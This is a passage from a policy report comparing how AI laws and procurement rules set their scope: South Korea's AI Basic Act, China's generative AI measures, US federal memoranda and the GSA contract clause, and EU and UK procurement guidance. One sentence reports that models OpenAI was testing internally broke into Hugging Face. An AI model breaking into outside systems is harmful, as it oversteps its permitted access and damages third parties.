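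Other proposals keep a threshold but let it change over time. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Kumar and Manning examined a simpler option, a threshold at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. That would keep the number of covered models from growing rapidly, but it would not reduce under-inclusion, because the threshold would rise with the largest runs and the frontier models that McCandlish described would fall further below it.

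## South Korea and China

South Korea uses the same figure as the American states, 10^26 operations, to identify the most capable AI, and has separate rules for sensitive uses and generated content. China's main rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a generative service to the public, regardless of the model's size.

### Three categories in the Korean Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, together with an enforcement decree that fills in the details. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, notes that it regulates only three areas:

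| Category | What decides whether AI is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | Training compute and two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents, report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| High-impact AI | A listed use, and how serious the risk is | Tell users in advance, explain results, allow human oversight, keep records |
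| Generative AI | The kind of output | Tell users in advance, label the output |

The categories can overlap. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply. A medical assistant built on a very large language model could fall into all three categories.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, so South Korea's safety duties for the most capable AI were arguably not the world first that Korean officials called them.

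### The decree's test for high-performance AI

BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) lists three conditions that must all hold. BSA is a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

1. The AI's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. Its developer built it with the most advanced AI technology, and it runs on such technology.
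3. It poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

*Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the same three conditions. But Cooley (2026), another law firm, mentions only compute in describing the draft decree, and BSA itself writes later in its submission that any AI above the threshold is covered. The difference would matter to the developer of a very large weather model, which would count as high-performance AI if compute alone were enough but would probably fail the third condition.

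A developer below 10^26 can be sure that it is outside the class, but because the second and third conditions have no figures, one above 10^26 cannot be sure that it is inside. The owner of an ageing model could also use the second condition to argue that the model no longer belongs in the class, much as it could under the EU's relative standard.

The decree's threshold is a total of 10^26 operations. Some English-language accounts, including those from the Stimson Center and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, misstate it as 10^26 operations *per second*.

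The ministry chose 10^26 partly because the United States had used it. While the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though the government expected some to appear. That report is hard to reconcile with the Center for Data Innovation's estimate that xAI's Grok 3 reached 10^26 in February 2025. The ministry may have doubted that estimate or thought that Grok 3 failed another condition.

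### When someone modifies a model

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice to implement these duties. According to BSA, the draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", but lets developers leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's capabilities, so failed experiments would probably not count. "Training-related" computation may also include the computing used to generate synthetic data.

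Under the draft, a company that substantially modifies an AI so that it enters the high-performance class takes on all the duties for that class. The draft does not define "substantial modification".

If a company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The company must then assess the risks of the whole model if the ministry considers the change substantial and the other two conditions hold. The original developer has no obligations under Article 32, the part of the Act that covers high-performance AI, because its own version was below the threshold.

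BSA objects that this puts the whole burden on the party that knows least about how the model was built. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't see the model's training data or test results. The objection is sound, though BSA's members include companies that would benefit from a narrower rule. BSA would make a company that modifies a model responsible only for the risks its changes create.

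The outcome under this rule also depends more on how close the original model was to the threshold than on how much the modifier changed it. If the original model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and was already high-performance AI, the same extra training would not have moved it into the class, and by BSA's description the modifier would seem to have no obligations. The European Commission's one-third rule avoids this problem, since it would require about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP of new training in the earlier example and 4 × 10^25 in this one.

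BSA also asks the ministry to state whether the duties apply to models or systems. The Act mainly regulates "AI systems", but a compute threshold describes a model. A working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider this question and whether training compute is still a suitable criterion. BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice until the group has finished.

### A model between the European and Korean thresholds

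Training a model with 420 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4.2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and half of South Korea's threshold.

| Training compute (FLOP) | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk | Not high-performance AI |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Not high-performance AI |
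| 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to carry systemic risk | High-performance AI if the other two conditions hold |

In the EU, the developer of the model in the middle row has the extra duties for systemic risk unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. In South Korea, the same developer has none of the duties in Article 32. If criminals used the model to attack a Korean power company, Article 32 would not require the developer to have considered this danger beforehand or to tell the ministry afterwards.

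Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls into this gap. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models probably do too, since McCandlish put most of them below 10^26 FLOP.

The EU can also designate a model that is below its threshold. Schwab and colleagues say South Korea can designate models too, but if all three of the decree's conditions are necessary, a designation could not extend the rules to a model that fails the first.

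How much the gap matters to people in South Korea depends on whether European rules change the model itself or only its paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views:

- Developers can sell an identical model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give others the minimum. Running two levels of disclosure costs little because building the model is the expensive part.
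- The safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Companies that sign the code would therefore follow it worldwide.

A Korean user may well get a model that its developer tested for the European market, while the Korean ministry has no right to see the results.

The two regimes differ even above 10^26. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Article 32 does require risk assessment, so they presumably distinguish a general duty to assess risk from a duty to carry out tests.

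### High-impact AI and the word "provide"

The ministry judges whether AI is high-impact by its use, regardless of training compute. DLA Piper's list of uses includes energy and drinking water, healthcare, nuclear safety, transport, biometric data in criminal investigations, recruitment and loan assessments. The seriousness of the risk also counts, so a listed use is not automatically high-impact. A company must assess whether its AI is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm the assessment.

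The Act lets the government add uses by decree (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET English translation). IAPP reports that the ministry deliberately added none. Civil society groups had objected to the draft decree, calling the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Industry representatives complained that the rules would make Korean AI less competitive.

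A more basic problem is that the Act applies to "AI business operators", which are either developers or "AI use businesses". Developers develop and provide AI, while AI use businesses offer AI products or services using AI that someone else developed. A bank that builds its own software to judge loan applications may be neither, because it provides its customers with loans, not AI, and nobody else developed the software.

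Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this case at a seminar in November. According to a report on the event, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), Kang was concerned that such a bank could plausibly argue that it is exempt and then not tell applicants that AI had judged them. Applicants who don't know that can hardly challenge the result. Kang did not claim that such banks are exempt.

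The EU's AI Act treats a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use as the system's provider. South Korea's wording, by contrast, could perversely reward a bank for building the software itself, since an outside supplier would clearly be a developer. It could also exempt the employer in the earlier chatbot example, which could argue that it offers jobs, not AI services.

Kang also described uncertainty about the listed uses. They include loan assessments, but it is unclear whether they also include insurance pricing or automated share trading. If an employee makes the final decision, someone has to work out how much the AI's score influenced it. Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as avoiding this question.

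### Labels for generative AI

The Korean Act defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images and other content by imitating the structure of their input data. As in Singapore's framework, the definition does not depend on a system's size or generality. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label its output. If people could mistake the output for something real, the label must be clear.

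Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology issued draft Enforcement Decree* records that the September 2025 draft exempted internal business use and output that is obviously AI-generated. These exemptions make sense for labels because labels protect people from being deceived, and staff who use their own company's tool generally know what it is. Exempting internal use would make much less sense for the high-performance class, because a dangerous model can do harm even if nobody outside the company uses it.

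### Small fines, a grace period and pending amendments

The ministry can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) on a company that fails to give users advance notice, fails to appoint a required Korean representative, or ignores a corrective order. It can therefore fine a developer that neglects its duties for high-performance AI only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the violation. For a company that can afford 10^26 operations, an order to suspend the violation is a far greater threat than the fine.

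The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 22, 2027 or later, before it imposes fines. The duties still apply during that period.

The definitions may change before then. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3. They pull in different directions:

- One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. If designation does not depend on compute, it could cover the model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
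- Another would add AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact list.
- A third would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours.
- A fourth would split labelling between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service companies, who would add visible ones.

In November, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The exception is defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover and for which the committee wants a separate law.

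### China's public-service test

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services that create text, images, sound, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

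The test has no compute or revenue threshold and no list of capabilities. It also applies to foreign companies that serve the mainland public, and the definition of a provider includes companies that offer access through a programming interface.

Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore give its staff a chatbot, and a laboratory can train a huge model, without coming under the Measures. A Chinese company that serves only customers abroad is also excluded.

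The Measures don't define "the public". An app that anyone can download is clearly public, but a trial with 10,000 invited users might not be, and neither might a tool sold only to law firms. A developer that runs a public chatbot is providing a service, but one that only posts an open-weight model's parameters for download has arguably published a technology and left others to provide the service.

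### Filing, and a lighter route for products built on filed models

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The phrase roughly means that a service could influence public opinion or encourage people to act together. It comes from older internet rules written with forums, blogs, live streaming and chat groups in mind. Although a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, developers of public chatbots file anyway, and in practice a filing works much like permission to launch.

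A 2024 technical document that guides the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical advice. The test questions mostly concern the content of a service's answers, and hacking ability is not a separate group.

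Many products do not have a model of their own. If a product directly calls a model that has already completed filing, its provider can use a lighter procedure, *registration* with the local branch of the CAC. The product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing and 105 products had registered.

For example, a travel company whose chatbot sends customers' questions to a filed model can register the chatbot rather than make a full filing. If the company first trains the model further on its own data, it is no longer just calling the filed model and may need a full filing. This resembles the EU's division between model providers and companies that build on their models, although China reached it through a rule about services.

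### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Newer Chinese rules have mostly added duties to the public-service test:

- Since September 1, 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden ones in the files' metadata. The labelling rules take their scope from earlier regulations, including the Interim Measures.
- An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. It mentions AI for the first time and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no threshold for powerful models.
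- In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI companions that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft again covers services for the mainland public. It would also require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

The companion draft uses the number of users as a test, as the EU does with its figure of 10,000 business users.

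### What the public-service test gets wrong

The table applies the Interim Measures to five imaginary systems.

| System | Do the Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A small model that writes birthday poems, on a website open to everyone in mainland China | Yes |
| A public travel chatbot that calls a filed model | Yes, with registration instead of a full filing |
| An agent that finds and exploits security flaws, used only by its developer's staff | No |
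| The same agent, sold only to customers abroad | No |
| A research model that can design dangerous viruses, kept inside a laboratory | No |

The poem generator probably can't do serious harm, but its provider is responsible for its content and may have to file. The hacking agent could break into other organisations' networks, yet the Interim Measures don't cover it because the public cannot use it. This risk is real, as models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. A Chinese developer in the same position would have had no duty under the Measures to assess its models beforehand. China's laws against hacking would still apply, but mainly after the damage was done.

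The Measures regulate what reaches the public, and the test suits that purpose. A poem generator can spread a political message or a defamatory claim even if its developer used little compute, while a private agent cannot spread either to millions of readers. The test is also easy to apply, because a company knows whether it is about to open a service to the public and a regulator can check by visiting the website. Better algorithms and distillation weaken compute thresholds but do not affect this test.

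Extending the Measures to all internal use would be a poor way to regulate the hacking agent, because it would also cover every office with a private chatbot. A separate rule for internal systems with dangerous capabilities would fit better. It would need a capability test or a compute threshold to identify those systems.

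## United States federal procurement rules

The United States government also buys AI, and it can set conditions in its contracts that Congress has never written into a statute. President Trump used this power in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

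A federal supplier must follow the terms of its contract, and the agency can end the contract if the supplier breaks them. Procurement rules can also change quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies order from, released its first draft of a contract clause on AI in March 2026 and had a final version in force by October 19. Congress passed none of its frontier AI bills in that time.

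The rules also have no minimum for training compute or company size, so they can cover a model with 3 billion parameters from a ten-person company. None of the state laws on frontier AI would cover that model. The rules are public, unlike the classified test in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models.

These rules place no obligations on a company that doesn't sell to the government, and a new president can revoke most of them. They mostly cover government data, political bias and documentation rather than catastrophic risk.

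### The exception for embedded AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issues memoranda that agencies must follow. Agencies pass many of their requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

OMB Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers AI systems and services that agencies acquire. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. It also requires agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

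The memorandum takes its definition of an AI system from a federal statute, the Advancing American AI Act. The definition includes software with a built-in AI function as well as software made mainly for AI. But it excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives word processors and map navigation as examples.

OMB tells agencies to ask two questions before they use this exception:

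- Is the product widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency?
- Does it have substantial purposes other than AI?

An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably pass both tests, but a word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably fail the second.

The exception means agencies don't have to treat every spell checker as an AI purchase. It works less well now that the assistant in a word processor can draft a whole report, because the second question is about what else the product does. The same model can fall under M-25-22 as a chatbot but not as a feature of an office suite. The answer may also change after the purchase, even if the supplier hasn't altered the software, if staff let the assistant do all the writing and so use the software mainly for its AI.

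M-25-22 also leaves out AI in national security systems, most AI bought for research, and AI that a contractor uses in its work when the contract doesn't call for it.

### High-impact AI

OMB's companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets extra requirements for *high-impact AI*. The definition, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect interests such as civil rights, access to housing, credit, jobs or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this category replaced two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affects rights and one for AI that affects safety.

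Whether an AI use is high-impact depends on what the agency uses the system for, not on the model's size or the supplier's description of the product. The EU's intended-purpose test, by contrast, starts with the supplier's description. Using a chatbot to recommend which disability claims to reject is probably high-impact, but using the same chatbot to draft a staff newsletter isn't.

According to ML Strategies, the agency must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its likely effects. National Law Review adds that the agency must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, stop any use that doesn't comply, and publish its waivers from these requirements. These duties fall on the agency, but they will also affect suppliers, because the agency can't test a product or assess its effects without some help from its maker. Under M-25-22, agencies should look for foreseeable high-impact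 uses before they buy.

The two memoranda define the term slightly differently. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 restates this as "the primary basis". If a caseworker gives equal weight to an AI score and an interview, the score is a principal basis for the decision, but it is hard to call it the primary one. The wording in M-25-21 should prevail, since the footnote adopts that memorandum's definition.

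Either wording leaves room for argument when a person signs off on the result. An official who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, so the output is in practice the main basis for the decision, whatever the agency's procedures require. But the agency itself decides whether the output is the main basis, and it has more work to do if it decides that it is. Wiley notes that M-25-21 also lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, which should limit agencies' room to decide in their own favor.

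### What counts as a large language model

Executive Order 14319 applies to *large language models* (LLMs). It defines an LLM as a generative AI model "trained on vast, diverse datasets" that allow it to "generate natural-language responses to user prompts".

The definition sets no numerical threshold for compute, parameters or data, which makes it harder to evade but also harder to apply. The small distilled model in the earlier example falls below the European Commission's compute threshold, but its 2 trillion tokens on all kinds of subjects are surely a vast and diverse dataset. A model trained only on court rulings might not meet the definition because its data is not diverse. A general model that a company later fine-tunes on court rulings would still meet it, because its original training counts.

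The definition also fits poorly with the order's stated reasons. Two of Trump's three examples of biased AI were about images. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. A model that only makes images gives no natural-language responses, so it isn't an LLM under the order's definition.

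### What suppliers must provide

The order directed agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model's answers to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into those answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

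OMB's Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turns this into contract terms. It covers any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency deploys or modifies it. Agencies must also request information about LLMs that are part of other software, and the memorandum has no exception for common commercial products. An office suite that M-25-22 does not cover can therefore still fall under M-26-04.

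At a minimum, the agency must ask the supplier for:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary document about the model, system or data, covering matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three items, and a general email inbox is enough for the fourth, so the requirements add little work. Meeting them does not show that a model is unbiased.

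An agency that wants more information can ask about training methods, the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the EU's AI Act. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

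Many agencies buy LLMs from resellers or from companies that build them into larger products. OMB tells agencies to take into account that such a supplier may know little about the model and depends on the developer's willingness to help. It does not exempt resellers, and those that add their own filters or fine-tuning may also have to disclose them.

Agencies don't have to apply the memorandum to a model they acquire under a free, open-source licence, though they should still check the model before using it. This exemption covers an agency that downloads such a model, but probably not one that pays a company for access to the same model on the company's servers.

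OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) on May 8, and it took effect the same day. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA's contract clause went through two drafts in 2026 before the final version:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
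|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases of products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| AI inside common software | Exempt through the statutory definition | Exempt, along with "incidental" LLM functions | Covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools |
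| Another company's model | The contractor answers for that company | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Allowed, with limits on foreign control | Limits on foreign control, relaxed for fully open models |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of its supplier's discretionary policies. It came out shortly after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", in the words of Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

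The draft made the *prime contractor*, the company that signs the contract with the government, responsible for the conduct of any *service provider*, a company outside the contract that supplies, runs or licenses the AI. A small reseller of a chatbot would have had to promise that the chatbot wouldn't refuse lawful requests, although only the developer could change how it responded.

According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors strongly criticised the earlier draft's breadth and its treatment of foreign AI. In June, GSA dropped the requirement to use only American AI, limited the government's licence to the work described in each contract, and restricted the clause to LLMs that process government data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that this last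 change narrowed the clause less than it seemed to, because "government data" included everything the government typed in and everything the model produced, and the revised draft didn't define "processed by" or "incidental".

The June draft also required contractors to pass its duties down the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this could include companies with no part in the government's contract. This made little sense for open-weight models, because a developer that posts its model for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is using it and has no reason to sign anything. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these obligations unworkable. Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted by Will (2026) in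 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a *subcontractor* now means a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. The effect on a reseller depends on where the model runs:

- If the reseller sends an agency's questions to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data. The reseller must pass the clause on to the developer, who may refuse to accept it.
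- If the reseller downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives the data and doesn't count as a subcontractor. The reseller is still responsible for meeting the clause.

The rule suits a clause about protecting data but is less suited to the provisions on accuracy and bias, because the developer has the most influence over accuracy and bias even if it never sees a government document.

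The final clause also distinguishes between kinds of open model. A *fully open model* has public architecture, parameters, code and training data, and the contractor need not pass the limits on foreign control down to subcontractors for such a model. This exception does not cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose training code and data are not public. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can look for foreign interference more easily when they can see the training data. But few capable models come with their training data, so few suppliers will benefit.

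GSA removed most of the language about unbiased AI principles. A contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the LLM give factual answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test the LLM for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. McSherry is right that a supplier can't know in advance what would fail such a test, and GSA has not promised to publish its benchmarks. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, did not comment on the final version.

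GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a departure from its usual regulations that it can adopt without first completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause from late September and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA was scheduled to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of standing contracts, on November 6. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come, so the definitions could change again.

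### Four products under the rules

Suppose a civilian agency buys four products through GSA contracts. The table shows which rules apply to each.

| Product | M-25-22 (buying AI) | M-25-21 (high-impact AI) | M-26-04 (LLM principles) | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Yes | Depends on use | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant inside a popular office suite | Probably not | Depends on use | Yes | Yes, if it is a material feature and handles government data |
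| Image generator | Yes | Unlikely | Only if the agency chooses | No, unless an LLM is a material feature |
| Small text model in a benefits-eligibility tool | Yes | Yes, if decisions rest mainly on its output | Only if the model is an LLM | Only if the model is an LLM |

The chatbot is the easiest to classify because AI is its main function, it meets the definition of an LLM, and it handles whatever staff type into it.

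The rules that apply to the office assistant have changed considerably since April 2025. Under M-25-22, an agency could treat the suite as an ordinary software purchase. M-26-04 now requires the agency to ask for the four items about the suite's LLM, and GSA's clause expressly includes document tools. The clause doesn't apply if the agency buys the suite but doesn't require the assistant, use it, or let it process government data. It could apply again if staff later switch the assistant on.

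An image generator is an AI system under M-25-22 because making images with AI is its whole purpose. For such tools, M-26-04 asks agencies to apply its documentation guidance "where practicable". A supplier whose model draws the Founding Fathers inaccurately may therefore have no duty to document how it handles bias, although such pictures were one of Trump's reasons for the executive order that M-26-04 implements.

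The benefits tool matters most to the public. Suppose its supplier trained a model with 300 million parameters only on benefit rules and past decisions. The model reads each application and writes a recommendation. The dataset is neither vast nor diverse, so the model is probably not an LLM, and M-26-04 and GSA's clause don't require anything of the supplier. M-25-22 applies because the tool is specialised for agencies and fails the first question of the exception. If caseworkers mostly follow the recommendations, the tool is also high-impact under M-25-21, even though the model is far too small to meet a compute threshold. The agency must then test the tool and let applicants appeal.

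If the supplier had instead fine-tuned a small general-purpose model, all four rules would apply. Applicants would see the same recommendations, but the supplier would also have to provide the documents required for LLMs.

### When a model becomes a feature

Adding a model to a larger product can remove or create duties. A company that sells its chatbot only as part of a popular word processor may be exempt from M-25-22, but it loses that exemption if it customises the word processor for the agency.

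On its own, an image generator is largely outside the rules for LLMs. If the supplier puts it inside a chatbot that discusses a request and then draws the picture, the agency is buying a product that contains an LLM, so both M-26-04 and GSA's clause apply.

GSA's "material feature" test will cause disputes over products that are neither clearly covered nor clearly exempt. A case-management program might have fifty functions, one of which uses an LLM to summarise files. A supplier could call that feature minor. But if caseworkers read the summaries instead of the files, the feature affects every decision they make, and an agency would have good reason to call it material.

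A supplier can avoid more of these duties by selling a service instead of software. For example, a contractor's staff might use a chatbot to review benefit applications for an agency. According to Will, GSA's clause does not apply to tools that contractors use internally and the government neither receives nor accesses, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. The chatbot could therefore read thousands of applicants' files without being covered by the clause. M-25-22 and M-26-04 also exclude a contractor's incidental use of AI, though it would be hard to call the chatbot's use incidental if the contractor couldn't do the work without it. OMB foresaw part of this problem and told agencies to consider requiring suppliers to disclose the AI they use. Without that requirement, an agency may never learn that a chatbot helped decide who gets benefits.

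## Procurement clauses in other countries and technical standards

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all publish guidance for officials who buy AI. None of the main documents defines a general-purpose AI model, and each set of rules has a different trigger:

| | What triggers the rules | What the buyer does when a product has no single purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | The buyer adds them to a contract; whether the use is high-risk decides which form fits | Writes down the uses it intends |
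| UK guidance | A supplier uses AI in its bid or in its service | Starts from the problem it wants to solve |
| Japanese guideline | The system contains a large language model that produces text | Assesses the risk of the planned uses |

### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their contracts. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. Both are voluntary, and the Commission calls them working documents. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* quotes the official commentary, which recommends the light version for systems that are not high-risk but could still threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The commentary also says the clauses should apply until the AI Act applies in full. Since the EU has postponed the high-risk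 rules to December 2027, buyers may need the clauses for longer than their drafters expected.

The full form copies the Act's definition of an AI system and adds a description that the buyer writes in an annex. In the annex, the buyer may list even an algorithm that isn't AI under the Act, such as a fixed points formula for allocating housing, but that formula wouldn't meet the definition at the front of the form. The light form avoids this conflict by defining an AI system as whatever the buyer lists.

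The light form is stricter in two places. It requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions and assess effects on fundamental rights, while the full form makes both optional. The drafters presumably expected the Act itself to cover these matters for high-risk systems.

For a chatbot, the definition of intended purpose matters most. Under the Act, the supplier's documents largely determine that purpose, whereas the clauses start from the use "intended by the Public Organisation", although the supplier's instructions and sales material still count.

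Suppose a city buys a chatbot for its employees and gives the purpose as "general office work". The supplier must test the chatbot against measures that suit this purpose, but the purpose is too vague to show which measures those are. If the city instead lists drafting letters, summarising minutes and translating leaflets, it can set an accuracy level for each. An employee who uses the chatbot to rank job applicants is then using it outside its purpose, but the supplier must still consider that risk because the clauses also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

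If the city adds hiring to the list, it needs the full version of the clauses, and the supplier must complete a conformity assessment before delivery. A supplier that signs such a contract can hardly argue later that it had excluded hiring. The clauses could therefore settle who is responsible, which under the Act depends on the supplier's wording. But a large developer with standard terms may well refuse to sign.

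The clauses are also poorly suited to products built on another company's model. They cover "all data sets used in the development of the AI System", and according to a drafting note, the article on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A small firm that builds an assistant on Claude or GPT does not have that access. The clauses do not mention general-purpose models, and the closest they come is a line on documenting the supplier's use of other companies' "pre-trained systems or tools".

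In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the clauses' article on accuracy and security "an empty shell" because its requirements are in annexes that the buyer has to fill in. Few public bodies have the expertise to do that well, so suppliers will often set the terms. The problem is worse for a chatbot than for a CV sorter, because a chatbot has many uses and the buyer has to set a separate standard for each.

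### British guidance

The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a notice to central government departments and their agencies, covers suppliers that use AI, whatever they sell. It suggests that departments ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether AI is part of the product or service they are offering. Under the notice, departments should not score answers to these standard questions.

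The question about the product covers any "AI or machine learning technologies", so the supplier of a frontier model and the supplier of an email service with an old spam filter both have to answer yes. The question is very broad, but this does little harm because the supplier only has to write a short description.

The notice gives the example of a department that wants a video-conferencing service mainly for its call quality. A supplier may include transcription or live translation that uses generative AI, and the department then needs contract terms to stop the supplier from training models on its meetings. The British approach can therefore reveal an AI feature in ordinary software, which one of the American purchasing memoranda would often exempt. The weakness is that departments don't have to ask suppliers whether they use AI.

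British definitions are broad too. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) describe AI as technology that performs tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence", a definition that would include a 1980s chess program. The UK Government's AI Playbook for public servants (2025) uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and describes generative AI by its output. It doesn't define foundation models, though it mentions them when explaining how agents work.

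When a product has no single purpose, British buyers are supposed to consider their own needs. *Buyer’s Guidance* from Crown Commercial Service, the agency that runs central purchasing agreements, tells them to start with a problem statement. *Procuring trust*, from the law firm Gowling WLG, similarly warns that buyers cannot tell from the label "AI" what they are getting, so they have to specify the use.

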